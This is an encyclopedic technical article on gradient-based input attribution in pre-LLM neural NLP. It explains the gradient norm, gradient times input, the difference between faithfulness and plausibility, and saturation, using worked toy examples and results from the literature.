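# Gradient norm and other input attribution methods in neural NLP before large language models

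## Neural text models and the question input attribution asks

Input attribution methods explain one output of a neural network by giving each word in the input text a number for how much it mattered to that output. When a classifier labels a restaurant review positive, for example, "delicious" might get a high number and "the" a number close to zero. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs that process human language, worked on such methods from about 2014 to 2022, as neural networks replaced systems that were easier to inspect. The simplest method, the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word.

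One common older system was a linear classifier on word counts. It holds one weight for each pair of a vocabulary word and a class, and it scores class $k$ by adding up

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_w n_w W_{w,k}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs, $W_{w,k}$ is its weight for the class and $b_k$ is a constant. Explaining a decision takes no extra method here. Word $w$ contributed exactly $n_w W_{w,k}$, and its weight is the same in every document.

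Word counts ignore word order. Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example "it was not good, it was actually quite bad". Swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the meaning but leaves the counts, and therefore the score, unchanged. Engineers worked around this by hand-writing extra features, such as "this word is X and the previous word is Y". Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, point out that people could in theory still inspect the importance of such features, but question how practical this is for a model with very many of them.

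Neural networks find the useful combinations during training, which saves the engineer work and often improves accuracy. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Zhang and Wallace saw a simple neural design as a strong contender to replace the standard linear baselines for classifying text. The drawback is that each word no longer has a single weight of its own. The effect of "good" on the score depends on whether "not" comes before it, and the network spreads that dependence over thousands or millions of parameters.

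### Tokens and embeddings

A text model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table to get a vector of numbers, the token's embedding. If $x_t$ is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and $E$ is the table with one row per vocabulary entry, the embedding is $e_t = x_t E$. Goldberg put the usual length of these embeddings at between about 50 and a few hundred. In the one-hot form, "dog" is as different from "cat" as it is from "thinking". Embeddings are parameters that training adjusts, and words used in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings, so what the model learns about "dog" carries over to "cat".

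This creates a difficulty that image models do not have. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang et al., 2021) contrasts the continuous pixels of an image with the discrete tokens of a text. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but the word "dog" can be changed slightly only by moving its embedding, and most of the points the embedding could move to correspond to no word. The embedding also consists of hundreds of numbers with no obvious individual meaning, and an attribution method has to combine its measurements of them into a single number.

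### The model families

Convolutional networks came to text from image recognition. The network slides a window of, say, five tokens along the text, joins the embeddings inside window $i$ into one long vector $w_i$, and computes $p_i = g(w_i W + b)$, where $g$ is a non-linear function, often the rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value of each dimension of the $p_i$ across all windows. One dimension may respond to phrases like "not good" wherever they occur. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) reported that a single such layer on top of pretrained embeddings performed remarkably well with little tuning. Pooling matters for attribution because small changes to a token do not affect the output if none of the largest values came from a window containing that token.

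A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a state vector at each one. In the simplest version, the new state is $h_t = g(e_t W^x + h_{t-1} W^h + b)$, and the last state represents the whole text. Goldberg notes that later tokens probably affect this last state more than early ones do. Training has a related problem called the vanishing gradient, in which the signal used to adjust the model weakens as it passes back through many steps.

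The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network built to reduce that fading. It adds a memory vector $c_t$ and controls access to it through gates, which are vectors of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and its own previous output:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the proposed new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory appears in the state $h_t$. A token can therefore matter by adding to the memory or by changing what happens to the content already there. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler, with two gates and no separate memory. Many classifiers ran one recurrent network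 from left to right and another from right to left, then joined the results.

Encoder-decoder models translate text with two networks. The encoder turns the source sentence into a vector, and the decoder generates the translation one token at a time from that vector and the tokens it has already produced. Goldberg reports that Sutskever and colleagues, in early work, fed in the source sentence in reverse so that its first word was close to the first word of the translation.

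Encoding a long sentence as a single vector loses detail. Bahdanau and colleagues addressed this in 2014 with attention, which lets the decoder draw on all the encoder's states. For each output token, the model computes an attention weight $\alpha_i$ for each source position $i$. The weights sum to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the encoder's state at position $i$. Belinkov and Glass reproduce a plot of these weights for an English sentence and its French translation, in which the model links the words of "European Economic Area" to their French counterparts despite the different word order. Such plots look like ready-made explanations of the model's output, and researchers later argued at length over whether they are.

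The Transformer, introduced in 2017, drops recurrence and also uses attention within a text. In every layer, each position takes in a weighted mix of information from the others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The smaller version of Google's BERT, released in 2018, stacks 12 such layers and has about 110 million parameters. Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words, and users then trained it further on their own tasks, such as sorting reviews. GPT-2 and similar language models use the same kind of layer, but each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, because these models predict the next token. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "good" also carries information about its neighbours, so a score for that vector is no longer a score for the word.

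### From the output to a gradient

All these classifiers end in much the same way. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, write the last step as two formulas:

$$s(k,X) = w_k \cdot h(X) + b_k, \qquad p(k \mid X) = \frac{\exp s(k,X)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp s(j,X)}$$

The vector $h(X)$ is the network's final representation of the text $X$. The first formula gives the logit, a raw score for class $k$. The second, the softmax, turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In a translation or language model, the "classes" are the tokens of the vocabulary, so $K$ is in the tens of thousands.

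An attribution method explains a single number, the target score, which can be a logit, a probability, the difference between two logits, or the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The choice matters because a logit reflects evidence for one class, whereas a probability also rises when a rival's logit falls. Poerner and colleagues suspect that this mixing explains some odd results in their two-class experiments. With two classes, the derivative of the probability $p_1$ with respect to any input equals $p_1(1-p_1)$ times the derivative of the logit difference $s_1 - s_2$. The two derivatives therefore rank the tokens identically and differ only in scale, by a factor of 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure.

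The gradient of the target score $F$ with respect to an embedding is the list of derivatives $\partial F / \partial e_t$, one for each entry of the vector. Each derivative is the rate at which $F$ would change if that entry moved slightly while everything else stayed put. Programs compute it by backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the networks. Goldberg describes a network as a graph of elementary operations. The forward pass computes every value from the inputs to the output. The backward pass starts at the chosen output with a derivative of 1 and works back, and each node $i$ gets

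$$d(i) = \sum_j d(j)\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial i}$$

with the sum running over the operations $f_j$ that use the value of $i$.

Goldberg's small example is $(ab+1)(ab+2)$. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the forward pass gives $ab=6$ and a result of $7 \times 8 = 56$. In the backward pass, the derivative with respect to $ab$ is $8+7=15$, because $ab$ appears in both factors. The derivative is then $15 \times 3 = 45$ for $a$ and $15 \times 2 = 30$ for $b$. Raising $a$ by 0.01 therefore raises the result by about 0.45.

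In training, the backward pass starts from the loss, and the program uses the derivatives to adjust the model's parameters. For attribution, researchers keep the parameters fixed, start the backward pass from the target score, and collect the gradients at the embeddings. Because the backward pass visits every node, one pass gives the gradient for every token, regardless of the text's length. Deleting words one at a time would require a separate run of the model for each word.

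### The attribution problem

An input attribution method takes a model, an input $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and one target score, and returns $T$ real numbers, one per token. Poerner and colleagues write the score of position $t$ for class $k$ as $\phi(t,k,X)$. For the text "great food" and the class "positive", a method might return $\phi(1,k,X) > \phi(2,k,X)$, meaning that "great" contributed more than "food" to a decision for that class. A user can also ask which words supported a class the model did not choose.

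Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, stress that such an explanation covers one class at one time step. Explaining a translation therefore requires repeating the procedure for every output token. Twenty source tokens and twenty output tokens give 400 scores, not counting the influence of the decoder's earlier output. Madsen and colleagues add that treating the steps separately may miss how the outputs depend on each other.

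For the linear classifier, the gradient solves the problem because the derivative of $s_k$ with respect to a word's count is that word's weight. Madsen and colleagues give this as the main argument for gradient explanations, but they also note that in a deep network the gradient gives only a linear approximation of the model around one input, which is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its output.

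Other researchers at the time plotted hidden activations, and Belinkov and Glass show a neuron whose value tracks the position in the sentence. The most common approach was probing, in which researchers froze a trained model, ran it over text that linguists had labelled, and trained a second classifier to predict, say, parts of speech from the hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Belinkov and Glass describe a probe that recovered the right tense from a translation model's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, although the model's translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Other work, which Sun and colleagues review, traced a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. Input attribution starts from one particular output, so it addresses what the model uses more directly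 than probing does, but it doesn't show what happens between the input and the output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The formal definition does not require the $T$ numbers to be correct, so even a random number generator satisfies it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans.

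The two can come apart over a single word. Poerner and colleagues take an example from the 20 newsgroups corpus, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups that classifiers learn to sort by group. One post in the electronics group discusses measuring distance by radio, and the sender's surname, Kolstad, stands in the header. The name occurs 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in posts from that group, so a classifier trained on the corpus probably learns it as a sign of electronics. An attribution method applied to a convolutional network marked "Kolstad" as evidence for the group. The human annotator, whose job was to mark the relevant words, did not, which is sensible for someone who knows that a surname has nothing to do with electronics. Grading the method against the annotator would count the mark as an error, when it is probably a correct report of a bad habit in the classifier.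 ("Probably", because word frequencies alone don't prove what the network learned. One would have to change the name and see whether the score drops.)

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations make users better at their work doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

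Poerner and colleagues wrote in their paper that a good method should reflect what the model attends to, not what humans attend to, yet Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper in a footnote, without giving a reason, among those that conflate the two standards. A likely reason is that the paper's tests give a method credit for highlighting words that ought to matter, such as the subject of a verb, when the model may have used something else to get the right answer.

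Attribution also assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, though they do not endorse it. It holds for the classifier on word counts but fails for "not good", where each word's contribution depends on the other, so a method that returns one number per word has to divide their joint effect somehow. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong on some inputs. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

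## The gradient norm of an input word

The gradient norm scores each token by the length of the gradient of the target score $F$ with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$:

$$\phi(t) = \left\| \nabla_t F \right\|, \qquad \nabla_t F = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_t}$$

The idea comes from sensitivity analysis, an older way of studying neural networks that scores each input variable by its squared derivative. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) cites examples from 1995 and 2003.

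### From pixels to words

NLP researchers adopted a version from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes and wanted to know which pixels of an image mattered most to the score of a given class. They approximated the class score near that image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has one derivative per colour channel, so they kept the largest absolute value for each pixel and called the result a saliency map. The brighter a pixel is in the map, the more a small change to it affects the score.

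"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested the maps in an object localisation contest, using boxes drawn around the bright regions. With five guesses per image, the method was wrong on 46.4% of the test images, although the network had not been trained on boxes. The winner, which had, was wrong on 29.9%. So the maps tend to highlight the object, though a separate step helped by extending the bright regions to neighbouring areas of similar colour. This is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a network may also recognise an object by its surroundings.

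Half a year later, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied the method to text in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*. Their network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and they used the method's scores to pick sentences for an automatic summary. They scored each word by the absolute value of one derivative but didn't explain how they reduced the many derivatives of an embedding to one. Later authors interpreted the score differently. Arras and colleagues describe it as a gradient magnitude, while Poerner and colleagues cite a follow-up paper, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014), for gradient times input, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

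Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) described the method for word embeddings in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. In their main experiment, they plotted the absolute value of every derivative instead of taking a norm per word, so a word with a 60-dimensional embedding appears as a row of 60 coloured cells. They averaged the values into one number per word only for a second model, which reproduces its input sentence. If they averaged absolute values, that number is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) divided by the number of dimensions.

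Three papers introduced the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, as a word score in 2016. In June, Arras and colleagues used its square to score words for a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. In September, Bansal, Belanger and McCallum, in *Ask the GRU* (2016), took a norm per word to explain why their system recommended a scientific paper to a user. In November, Hechtlinger, in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016), ranked the words of film reviews by L2 norm and reported finding no earlier work that used input derivatives for interpretation. Poerner and colleagues credit the L2 norm to Bansal and Hechtlinger. The squared version is a few months older and ranks the words identically, since squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers.

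### Why take the length

The first-order Taylor expansion explains what the norm measures. If each embedding $e_t$ moves by a small vector $\delta_t$, then

$$F(e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_T+\delta_T) \approx F(e_1,\dots,e_T) + \sum_{t} \nabla_t F \cdot \delta_t$$

If only token $t$ moves, by a distance $\varepsilon$, the target score changes by about $\varepsilon \,\|\nabla_t F\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the move and the gradient. This change is largest, at $\varepsilon \,\|\nabla_t F\|_2$, when the token moves in the direction of the gradient. The L2 norm is therefore the largest change in the score per unit of distance moved. Hechtlinger similarly treats the norm as the steepness of the slope and reasons that the word with the steepest slope affects the prediction most.

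Other norms correspond to other limits on how the embedding may change. If every entry may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm. If the sizes of the changes to all entries may add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the score changes most when only the entry with the largest derivative in absolute value changes. The score then changes by $\varepsilon$ times the L∞ norm, which is the maximum that Simonyan and colleagues took over colour channels. Madsen and colleagues list the L1, L2 and L∞ norms as options. These norms can rank words differently. A word with gradient $(3, 0)$ ranks above a word with gradient $(2, 2)$ under L2, by 3 to 2.83, but below it under L1, by 3 to 4.

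*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) also lists the plain sum of the derivatives among the common choices. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in this sum, so a gradient of $(2, -2)$ sums to zero even though the output is sensitive to changes in the embedding. The sum measures how fast the output changes when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and there is usually no reason to care about that direction.

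### A three-word example

Take a toy model that reads "the film dull" and adds up one term per word:

$$F = \sum_t g_t\,(w \cdot e_t), \qquad w = (2, -1)$$

The gate $g_t$ controls how much of word $t$ gets through to the output. The gates are constants here to keep the arithmetic simple. The gradient for word $t$ is then $g_t w$, and its L2 norm is $g_t \sqrt{5}$.

| Word | Embedding | Gate | Gradient | L2 norm |
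|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0.2) | 1 | (2, −1) | 2.24 |
| film | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 |
| dull | (1.5, −1.0) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 |

"The" has the largest norm, and "film" ties with "dull". The calculation is correct, since moving the embedding of "the" by 0.1 in the best direction raises $F$ by 0.224, while the same move for "dull" raises it by only 0.112. But the norm doesn't depend on the embeddings in the second column. It measures how strongly the output depends on a position, whatever word is there. If "superb" replaced "the" and the gate stayed at 1, the norm would still be 2.24.

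In a real network the gates depend on the words, which adds a term $(w \cdot e_t)\,\partial g_t/\partial e_t$ to the gradient. The word therefore has some influence on its own gradient norm, but that influence need not match the word's contribution. For this reason, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, say that gradients measure sensitivity, and they reserve the term "saliency" for methods that also account for the actual input vector, such as gradient times input.

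Hechtlinger's convolutional network behaved much like the toy model. It applied 250 filters to windows of three words and kept each filter's strongest response. When a window produces the strongest response for a filter, every position in it gets a gradient made of the filter's weights for that position, whichever word is there. In one review, the word with the largest norm was "ape", in the phrase "ape was outstanding", which Hechtlinger attributed to the two words after it. In a negative review, the four top-ranked words were "unfortunately", "dull", "painfully" and "becomes". "Becomes" begins the phrase "becomes painfully dull", so it probably ranks high because of "dull" two places later. A reader can still find the important phrase from such a ranking, but has to look at each word's neighbours too.

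A norm is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class. Hechtlinger's top four words for a positive review include "unconvincing", which presumably counted against the positive class. Arras and colleagues noticed that the squared norm lightly highlighted "ride" in a post about space even when the target class was not the motorcycle group.

If each word is a single input to the network, its derivative is a single number and keeps its sign. In a second experiment, Hechtlinger fed a network with two hidden layers a list of ones and zeros that recorded which words a review contained. He averaged each word's derivative over the 25,000 test reviews, which gave 0.096 for "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst". A linear classifier he built from these averages alone agreed with the network on 99.6% of the reviews. The network had therefore learned something very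 close to a linear classifier, and derivatives explain such a model well. This result doesn't apply to his convolutional network, in which a word's effect depends on its neighbours.

### Choosing the target score

The gradient also depends on which quantity is differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. In a related experiment, they generated images to represent a class and found that optimising the probability gave less striking images than optimising the logit. They attributed this to the probability's dependence on the other classes. Sun and colleagues also define the word score using the logit, while Madsen and colleagues use the probability. Many implementations use the loss because training code already computes it.

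Some of these choices matter less than they seem to. For a label $c$, the usual loss is $-\log p_c$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_t(-\log p_c) = -\frac{\nabla_t\, p_c}{p_c} = -\Big(\nabla_t s_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla_t s_j\Big)$$

where $s_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. The first equality means that, within one text, the loss and the probability of the same class give gradients that differ only by a constant factor. They rank the words identically. If one also divides each score by the sum over the sentence, as *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) does with the L1 norm, the scores themselves become identical.

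The logit can give a different ranking. By the second equality, the loss compares the logit of class $c$ with an average over all the classes. A word that raises every logit equally has a large norm for the logit and a norm of zero for the loss. Such a word has no effect on which class wins, so the loss or the probability seems the better target if the question is why the model preferred one class to another. (Later work on language models asks that question directly, with the difference between two logits as the target.)

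The gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the label, so differences in raw values between texts or models partly reflect differences in confidence. Denil and colleagues avoided this problem by inverting the prediction and computing the loss against the wrong label. With two classes and 99% confidence, the loss on the predicted label scales the gradient of the logit difference by 0.01, while the loss on the other label scales it by 0.99. The ranking of the words is the same with either loss.

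With more than two classes, the choice of label can also change the ranking. Li and colleagues used the correct label from the dataset. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) did the same, with the logit as target. In *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues used the class the model predicted, because they wanted to explain the prediction rather than the correct answer. The two labels differ only when the model is wrong, and using the correct label then explains a class the model didn't choose.

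| Work | Target score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues (images) | logit of the top class | maximum absolute value over colour channels |
| Li and colleagues (sentiment) | loss on the correct label | none, one absolute value per dimension |
| Arras and colleagues | output for a chosen class | squared L2 norm |
| Bansal and colleagues | predicted rating of a paper | norm |
| Hechtlinger | prediction for the review | L2 norm |
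| Wallace and colleagues | loss on the predicted label | L2 norm |
| *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* | logit of the correct class | L2 norm |

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the choices matter in practice. They used multilingual Transformers that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the same model a text in English and in translation, scored the words of both, and correlated the scores of matching words, on the assumption that a faithful method should treat translations alike. For the plain gradient, they combined two targets (the score of the top class and the loss on the correct label) with two reductions (the mean absolute value, which ranks words like L1, and the L2 norm). All four average correlations fell between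 0.566 and 0.568, so the choice makes practically no difference on this test. But an average can hide disagreements over particular sentences, and equal consistency doesn't prove that the four variants pick the same words.

### The sentiment experiment of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues trained three sentiment classifiers to see how recurrent networks build the meaning of a sentence from its words. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences with a sentiment label for each of their 215,154 phrases. The classifiers were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. All had 60-dimensional embeddings and hidden states. On whole sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive, their accuracies were 42.9%, 46.9% and 48.8%, respectively. With only two labels, they were 85.0%, 87.0%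 and 87.8%.

They then made heatmaps for three sentences built around the word "hate". For "I hate the movie", "hate" scored high in all three models. The simple network was also somewhat sensitive to the other words, the LSTM less so, and the bidirectional LSTM hardly at all. When the sentence also said that the speaker saw the movie last night, the simple network became even more sensitive to words unrelated to sentiment, although "hate" still stood out and all three models got the sentiment right. Li and colleagues suggested that the LSTMs' gates filter out irrelevant words, and in their introduction they attributed the success of LSTMs to this sharper focus.

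The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple network's heatmap highlighted only the second clause and gave "I hate the movie" scores close to zero, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues ran the network on "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently classified the clause as positive, so the negative classification must have come from the first clause. They reported this as a limitation of the method and suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear models.

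The low scores look like the effect of a vanishing gradient. Li and colleagues doubted that explanation because the network was evidently still using the first clause, but a gradient can vanish while the information survives. This can happen in a single recurrent unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$. Once a word has pushed the unit to about 0.995, it stays there, so the information is kept indefinitely. But the tanh curve is almost flat at that point, a condition called saturation, and each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03. After the five words of "though the plot is interesting", less than a ten-millionth of the gradient is left. Saturation would explain the low scores, but it is unknown whether it happened in the network of Li and colleagues.

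The failure also weakens the conclusion about LSTMs. If low scores for "I hate the movie" don't show that the simple network ignored the clause, high scores for irrelevant words don't show that those words distracted it. The heatmaps do show that, in these sentences, the LSTMs' sensitivity was more concentrated. But three sentences with the same obvious sentiment word aren't enough to establish that this is why the LSTMs were more accurate.

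Li and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use gradients. They averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence and scored each word by how far its embedding was from the average. This measure also picked out the sentiment words, even though it ignores everything the network does with the embeddings. A heatmap that highlights "hate" is therefore weak evidence that the method behind it has captured the network's computation.

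### Toolkits and cost

By 2019, anyone with a suitable model could compute gradient norms without implementing the method themselves. Wallace and colleagues had released AllenNLP Interpret, a free add-on to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's AllenNLP software. It covered six kinds of task, including question answering, sentiment classification and filling in hidden words. The software runs the model, treats its prediction as the correct label, computes the loss, and takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the token embeddings. When the output has several parts, such as the names of a person and a place in one sentence, it handles each part separately.

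The toolkit offered three saliency methods, the plain gradient and two that average gradients over several versions of the input. It used the L2 norm to reduce each method's output to one number per token, so the default scores were always unsigned. Users could replace a model in AllenNLP's existing demonstrations with their own version by changing one line of code. Adding a new classification task took about three lines to convert predictions into labels, plus some work on the web page.

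One demonstration used BERT on the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1%, "woman" 16.4% and "doctor" 10.0%. The gradient norms highlighted "her" and "emergency", from which Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT used the gendered pronoun and the hospital word to predict "nurse". This is a reasonable guess about a social bias in the model, but the norms show only that the loss was sensitive at those two positions. Changing "her" to "his" and comparing the probabilities of "nurse" and "doctor" would test the guess directly.

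The same toolkit included HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which makes natural use of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement word would change the loss most, then makes the swap and runs the model again to check the estimate. In one demonstration, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changed the prediction to negative for the review "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!"

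*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) notes that computing a gradient norm requires one forward and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova note that the gradient takes one line of code in a standard framework such as TensorFlow. Reading attention weights requires only the forward pass. Estimating the derivatives by changing one number slightly at a time would be far slower, since Hechtlinger's reviews, with 400 words and 50-dimensional embeddings, would each require 20,000 changes.

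*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* uses the plain gradient rather than more elaborate methods partly because it requires little computation. The gradient also had a use beyond explanation. Because the scores are differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, researchers could include them in the training objective to push a model towards relying on particular words.

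## Multiplying the gradient by the input and averaging gradients

The gradient norm has two weaknesses as a measure of importance. First, it has no sign and depends little on which word is present, which is why "the" scored highest in the three-word example. Second, it relies on the gradient at a single point, where the model's function may be flat or fluctuate. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding addresses the first weakness, and averaging gradients over many versions of the input addresses the second.

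### Gradient times input

Gradient times input scores token $t$ by the dot product of its gradient and its embedding:

$$\phi(t) = \nabla_t F \cdot e_t$$

In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil and two co-authors derived this formula by differentiating with respect to the word itself. A word isn't a number, but the one-hot vector $x_t$ that selects it consists of numbers. Since $e_t = x_t E$, the chain rule gives, for entry $j$ of that vector,

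$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,j}} = \nabla_t F \cdot E_j$$

where $E_j$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry $j$. For the word that actually stands at position $t$, $E_j$ is $e_t$, and the derivative is gradient times input. The method therefore costs one dot product per token more than the plain gradient.

The derivative describes how fast $F$ changes as the word's entry moves away from 1. Lowering the entry to 0 would turn the embedding into zeros. If $F$ were linear in the entry, it would fall by exactly $\nabla_t F \cdot e_t$. Gradient times input thus estimates how much $F$ would fall if a word's embedding were zeroed, and a single backward pass gives this estimate for every word.

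The one-hot vector also has derivatives for all the words that aren't at that position. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) derived the same formula for translation models in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. They ignore these derivatives because a zero in a one-hot vector only means that the token is some other word, whereas a zero in an image is a black pixel, which can carry information. They also warn that a word that occurs twice needs a separate copy of its embedding for each occurrence, because otherwise the software adds the gradients of the two positions together.

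In the three-word example, the model computes $F = \sum_t g_t\,(w \cdot e_t)$ for "the film dull". Suppose $F$ is the score for a negative review. The products are:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 2.24 | 0 |
| film | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.12 | 0.3 |
| dull | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −1.0) | 1.12 | 2.0 |

"Dull" now ranks first, and "the" drops from first place to last. The output is still very sensitive to changes in the embedding of "the", but that embedding adds nothing to the score. The three products sum to exactly $F = 2.3$ because this model is linear in the embeddings once the gates are fixed.

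### A test on film reviews

Denil and his co-authors tested the method by extracting sentences from IMDB film reviews. Their convolutional network built a vector for each sentence, then combined these into a vector for the review. This let them apply the formula to sentence vectors instead of word embeddings. They scored each sentence by the absolute value of its product and kept the highest-scoring sentences.

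They had no human-made extracts to compare with, so they trained a much simpler reference classifier on full reviews, using Naive Bayes, a standard method based on word frequencies. They then measured how often it correctly classified a review as positive or negative from the extract alone.

| Text given to the reference classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full review | 83.04% |
| Top 20% of sentences, convolutional network | 82.84% |
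| Top 20% of sentences, shallow network | 79.70% |
| Random 20% of sentences | 73.20% |
| First and last sentence | 68.62% |

The selected fifth of a review was almost as useful as the whole review. The first and last sentences did worse than randomly chosen ones, and Denil et al. noticed that many reviews open with the plot or with where the reviewer saw the film.

The experiment shows that the method finds sentences that express an opinion, but not that the convolutional network relied on them, because the accuracy was measured with a different classifier. The same scoring method gave a result three points lower with the shallow network, which added up word embeddings, so the result depends on the model as well as the attribution method. The experiment also didn't compare the method with the gradient norm. Because the method uses absolute values, a sentence that counted strongly against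 the predicted class could enter the extract as easily as one that supported it.

### Sensitivity and contribution

In the linear classifier on word counts, the weight $W_{w,k}$ is the score's sensitivity to word $w$. The word's contribution, the part of the score due to its presence in the text, is $n_w W_{w,k}$. If "awful" has a large weight but doesn't occur in a review, it contributes nothing to that review's score.

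Because of the same distinction, Bastings and Filippova count gradient times input, but not the plain gradient, as a measure of saliency. Sensitivity shows where a small change to the input could change the model's prediction, while contribution shows why the model gave a particular review a high score.

Gradient times input and the mean absolute gradient differ partly because only the first keeps the sign. Ding and colleagues compared the two on a German-English translation model. In one example, the mean absolute gradient gave the German word "nur" ("only") a high score for several English words, including "should", although the reference translation leaves "nur" out. Gradient times input gave "nur" a strongly negative score for "should". Both results may be accurate, since a word that makes an output less likely does influence it, but anyone looking for the source of "should" wants only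 the words that made it more likely.

Multiplying by the input has its own drawbacks, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses for images. If black is 0, black pixels always get a score of 0, so the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises the ball perfectly. The product also tends to look sharper than the gradient, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the picture itself. Similarly, in text, a word whose embedding has a small norm tends to get a low score and a word whose embedding has a large norm a high score, regardless of how the network uses them.

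All of these drawbacks come from treating zero as the absence of information. (Other researchers later showed that adding a constant to every input can change such scores even when the network cancels out the constant.) Smilkov and colleagues still accepted multiplying by the input when the goal is to divide up the total score, as in a linear model, and showed their images both with and without it.

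### Saturation

Multiplying by the embedding doesn't help when the gradient is misleading. Suppose the toy model turns its score into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the two-class form of the softmax. For "the film dull", the probability is $\sigma(2.3) = 0.909$. If all the embeddings were zero, it would be $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the three words together raise the probability by 0.409.

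The slope of the sigmoid at 2.3 is only $0.909 \times 0.091 = 0.083$. Every gradient is multiplied by this slope, so the products fall to 0, 0.025 and 0.166. They sum to 0.19, less than half of the actual rise. The shortfall grows as the model becomes more confident. With a score of 10, the slope is about 0.00005, so the products would be close to zero, as if the words had almost no effect, even though they made the prediction almost certain.

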